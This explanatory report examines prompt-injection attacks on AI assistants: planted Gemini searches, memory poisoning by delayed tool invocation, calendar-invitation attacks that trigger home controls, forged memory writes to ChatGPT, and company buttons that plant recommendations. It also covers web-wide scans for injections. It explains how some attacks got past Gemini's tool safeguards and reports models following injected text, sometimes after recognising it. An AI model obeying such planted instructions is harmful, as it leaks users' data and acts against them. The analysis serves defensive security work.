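
By 2025, an attacker could use a planted search to request a person's private data, because Gemini could read the search as an instruction while it had access to the person's saved information. Earlier, an attacker could use a planted search to promote a website but not to request data, because Google's ranking system treated searches as evidence of the person's interests. An attacker targeting Gemini no longer needed to work out which keywords would promote a particular site, but did need wording that Gemini would follow.

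A long search history was an obstacle to both attacks. Xing and colleagues suspected that volunteers' genuine searches interfered with the long-term attack, and Tenable flooded the history so that Gemini would not overlook the planted entries. In 2013 an attacker could add about 50 searches a minute before Google flagged them as automated. Tenable's script made about 30 a minute, which would be under that limit if Google still applied it.

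### Request tokens and their cost

As a defense, Xing and colleagues proposed requiring each request to include a token, a value that the service puts in its own pages. An attacker's page cannot normally read the token from Google's page, so it cannot include the token in a forged search. The token is therefore evidence that a request began on Google's own site.

Requiring a token prevents the service from learning from what people do elsewhere. For example, Google recorded searches that people entered on other companies' pages, and those would not have carried a token. Xing and colleagues argued that browsers could not solve this problem for Google, because Google had chosen to accept such requests to collect more data. They hoped that websites would start to weigh the benefits of personalization against its security risks.

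Google could answer searches that arrive without a token but leave them out of the account's history. People could still search from other sites, and Gemini would lose only some material for personalization. This seems a better tradeoff now than in 2013, when a forged search could at worst change some rankings. It would not remove searches already planted or help with text that outsiders are allowed to send, such as emails and calendar invitations.

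### Attacks through memory, calendars and links

In February 2025, Johann Rehberger used a document to plant false facts in Gemini's saved information (*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Embrace The Red). Later that year, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini-powered assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). LayerX reported in October 2025 that a malicious page could use a forged request to write to ChatGPT's memory. Microsoft (2026) found real companies using website buttons to plant recommendations for themselves in the memory of several assistants.

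| Attack | Who can write the text | Where the text stays | What triggers it | Possible harm | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted searches (Tenable) | A site that the signed-in victim visits | Google search history | The victim greets Gemini | Saved information leaks if the victim clicks a link | None reported |
| False memories (Embrace The Red) | The author of a document the victim gives Gemini | Gemini's saved information | The victim replies to a question, and Gemini saves the text for later conversations | False facts influence Gemini's answers | None reported |
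| Calendar invitations (Nassi and colleagues) | Someone who knows the victim's email address, if the calendar accepts the invitation | The title of an event | The victim asks about upcoming events | Gemini deletes events, opens windows at home or starts a video call | None reported |
| Forged memory requests (LayerX) | A site that the signed-in victim visits | ChatGPT's memory | The victim next uses ChatGPT | ChatGPT adds malicious code to a program it writes | None reported |
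| "Summarize with AI" buttons (Microsoft) | The owner of a site or sender of an email whose link the victim clicks | The assistant's memory | The victim later asks for advice | The assistant favors the company | 31 companies |

Rehberger's attack made Gemini wait for the user's next message because Gemini generally would not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it was processing an untrusted document. Rehberger's document made Gemini include a conditional instruction in its summary and end by asking whether the user wanted to learn more. If the user answered with a word such as "yes," Gemini treated saving the memories as the user's own request. In the demonstration, Gemini recorded that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

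Several of the calendar attacks used the same delay. The victim asked Gemini about the week's events, which brought the attacker's event title into the conversation, and then thanked Gemini for the answer. Gemini responded to the thanks by turning on a boiler or opening a window. Google had prevented Gemini's calendar component from directly starting the component that controls the home, but the calendar's output reached the central model, which could start either. Tenable's "Hello" trigger also linked the attacker's instruction to something the user typed, but Tenable does not say whether getting past a safeguard required this.

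The calendar attacks could do more damage than the search-history attack because Gemini had more powerful tools. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analyzed as high to critical risk. Their likelihood score covers the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time, how often the opportunity arises, and what the victim has to do. It doesn't include how often Gemini follows the instruction, so the rating is good evidence that the attacks were easy to attempt, but not that they usually worked. The researchers tested them only on their own accounts.

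Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, about six weeks before Tenable reported the search-history flaw. In a statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical," although the researchers had sent it videos of the attacks working. Google also said it had made the issue a high priority and had deployed several of its layered defenses in response. By contrast, it had rated Rehberger's attack low in both likelihood and impact.

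It is harder to keep outsiders from adding entries to a calendar than to a search history, because calendars are meant to receive invitations from other people. Users can choose to accept invitations automatically only from known senders, but Google warns that this setting may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. Nassi and colleagues suggest that the warning may discourage people from choosing the safer setting. No outsider needs to add entries to someone's search history, so Google could block forged searches without removing anything users expect.

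Where the text is stored also affects how often the assistant reads it. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), the event used in the calendar attack can remain in the calendar, but it affects Gemini only when a question leads Gemini to fetch it, and even then the attack may fail. A planted search has the same limitation. Memory may be more reliable for an attacker, since assistants keep it specifically for later conversations. But a user can recognize a false memory more easily than one odd search among thousands, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved Rehberger's.

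The LayerX attack is the closest of the four to Tenable's. In both, a malicious page uses the visitor's existing login to write text to their account, and the text is available on every device where they use that account. LayerX's attack needs one fewer step because the instruction goes directly into memory. But LayerX withheld the technical details to prevent others from copying the attack, so readers have little basis for judging how reliable the method was.

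LayerX also wrote that the flaw allowed attackers to "execute remote code," but its example supports this only in part. In the example, ChatGPT wrote a program that would download more code from the attacker's server, and the user would still have had to run the program. ChatGPT included a warning, though LayerX considered it easy to miss. The attack endangers people who run generated code without reading it, but the forged request alone did not take control of the victim's computer.

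Of these reports, only Microsoft's has evidence that the attack was used outside demonstrations. Many assistants accept links that open a new conversation with a prompt already filled in. A company can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives as the user's own message, a defense that checks only outside material for instructions would miss it.

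Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, not criminal groups, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One sold security products. Some of the prompts contained whole passages of advertising. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package that website owners can install to add the buttons.

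Microsoft's report is strong evidence that companies want to influence what assistants remember, but it does not show how often they succeed, because Microsoft counted attempts and did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the text. Microsoft found that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some methods reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. In 2013, Xing and colleagues predicted that people would attack personalization for money, and their own test attacks aimed to promote a website.

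### Injected text on the public web

Prompt injections also appear on ordinary web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches to exclude articles and tutorials about the subject, they found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

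The researchers' total of 15,387 injections, often rounded to 15,300, also includes some they found through Censys and Shodan, two services that catalog internet-connected computers. They searched these services specifically for suspicious phrases, so only the Common Crawl figures indicate how common injections are.

Most of the injections were attempts to disrupt AI systems or keep them away. Common examples were instructions to produce random numbers, not to reuse personal information, or to include a particular word that would reveal the model as a bot. About 1,500 were meant to improve the reputation of a person, product or website, and only 13 were meant to extract private data. Website operators had written about 80% of the injections in Common Crawl themselves. An attack like Tenable's, in which a site tries to steal a visitor's data through an assistant, would have been very unusual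 in this collection.

The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarize the page containing each one. They presented every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 trials (1.6%). Small models reading plain text had the highest rate of any group, at 8%. Closed-source models, including GPT models, followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials.

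Models may have followed injections more often in plain text because converting the page removed clues that the instruction had been hidden. A search history could present the same problem, since a list of queries has no hidden sections or page layout to make a planted entry look suspicious. But the trials cannot be used to estimate how often Tenable's attack would succeed, because most of the injections were crude and Khodayari and colleagues tested only summaries, without an assistant's tools or stored memories. In six trials, the model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

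Google searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches, had people check them, and published the results in April 2026. The matches included pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners. It did not find significant use of the more advanced exfiltration methods that researchers had published in 2025.

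Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated. This is plausible as assistants gain more access to private data and attackers automate more of their work, but three months of growth from an unknown starting point is limited evidence for it.

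Some evidence suggests that people are sharing ready-made injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their collection, though they found no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on multiple websites and took this as a sign of organized tools. The same template can also appear on many websites without a coordinated campaign, because unrelated owners can install the same code, such as the software package that Microsoft found.

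### Why these scans miss private histories

Common Crawl contains pages that its software can fetch without signing in. Search histories, calendars and assistants' memories are available only through a person's account. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their results may underrepresent content behind a login, and Google's scan left out most social media for a similar reason. Neither scan would find searches planted by an attacker, even if they were in a million accounts.

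A scan might still find the page that launched the attack, because the page has to supply the search text. But the attacker could encode the text or have the script assemble it only when a visitor arrives. Tenable also split its instruction across three searches, none of which needed to contain any of the usual phrases. Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site can show harmless content to an archive's software and serve the injection only to its intended targets. Even if a scan found the page, it could not show how many signed-in people had visited or what had reached their accounts.

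Google's April report covers only the public web. Microsoft came closer to measuring a private channel because it could examine links in email traffic. Google is in the best position to do something similar for search history. It could check its records for searches addressed to Gemini, especially repeated ones that arrived from another website within a few seconds. That would reveal attempted attacks, and comparing them with Gemini's replies could show how many worked.
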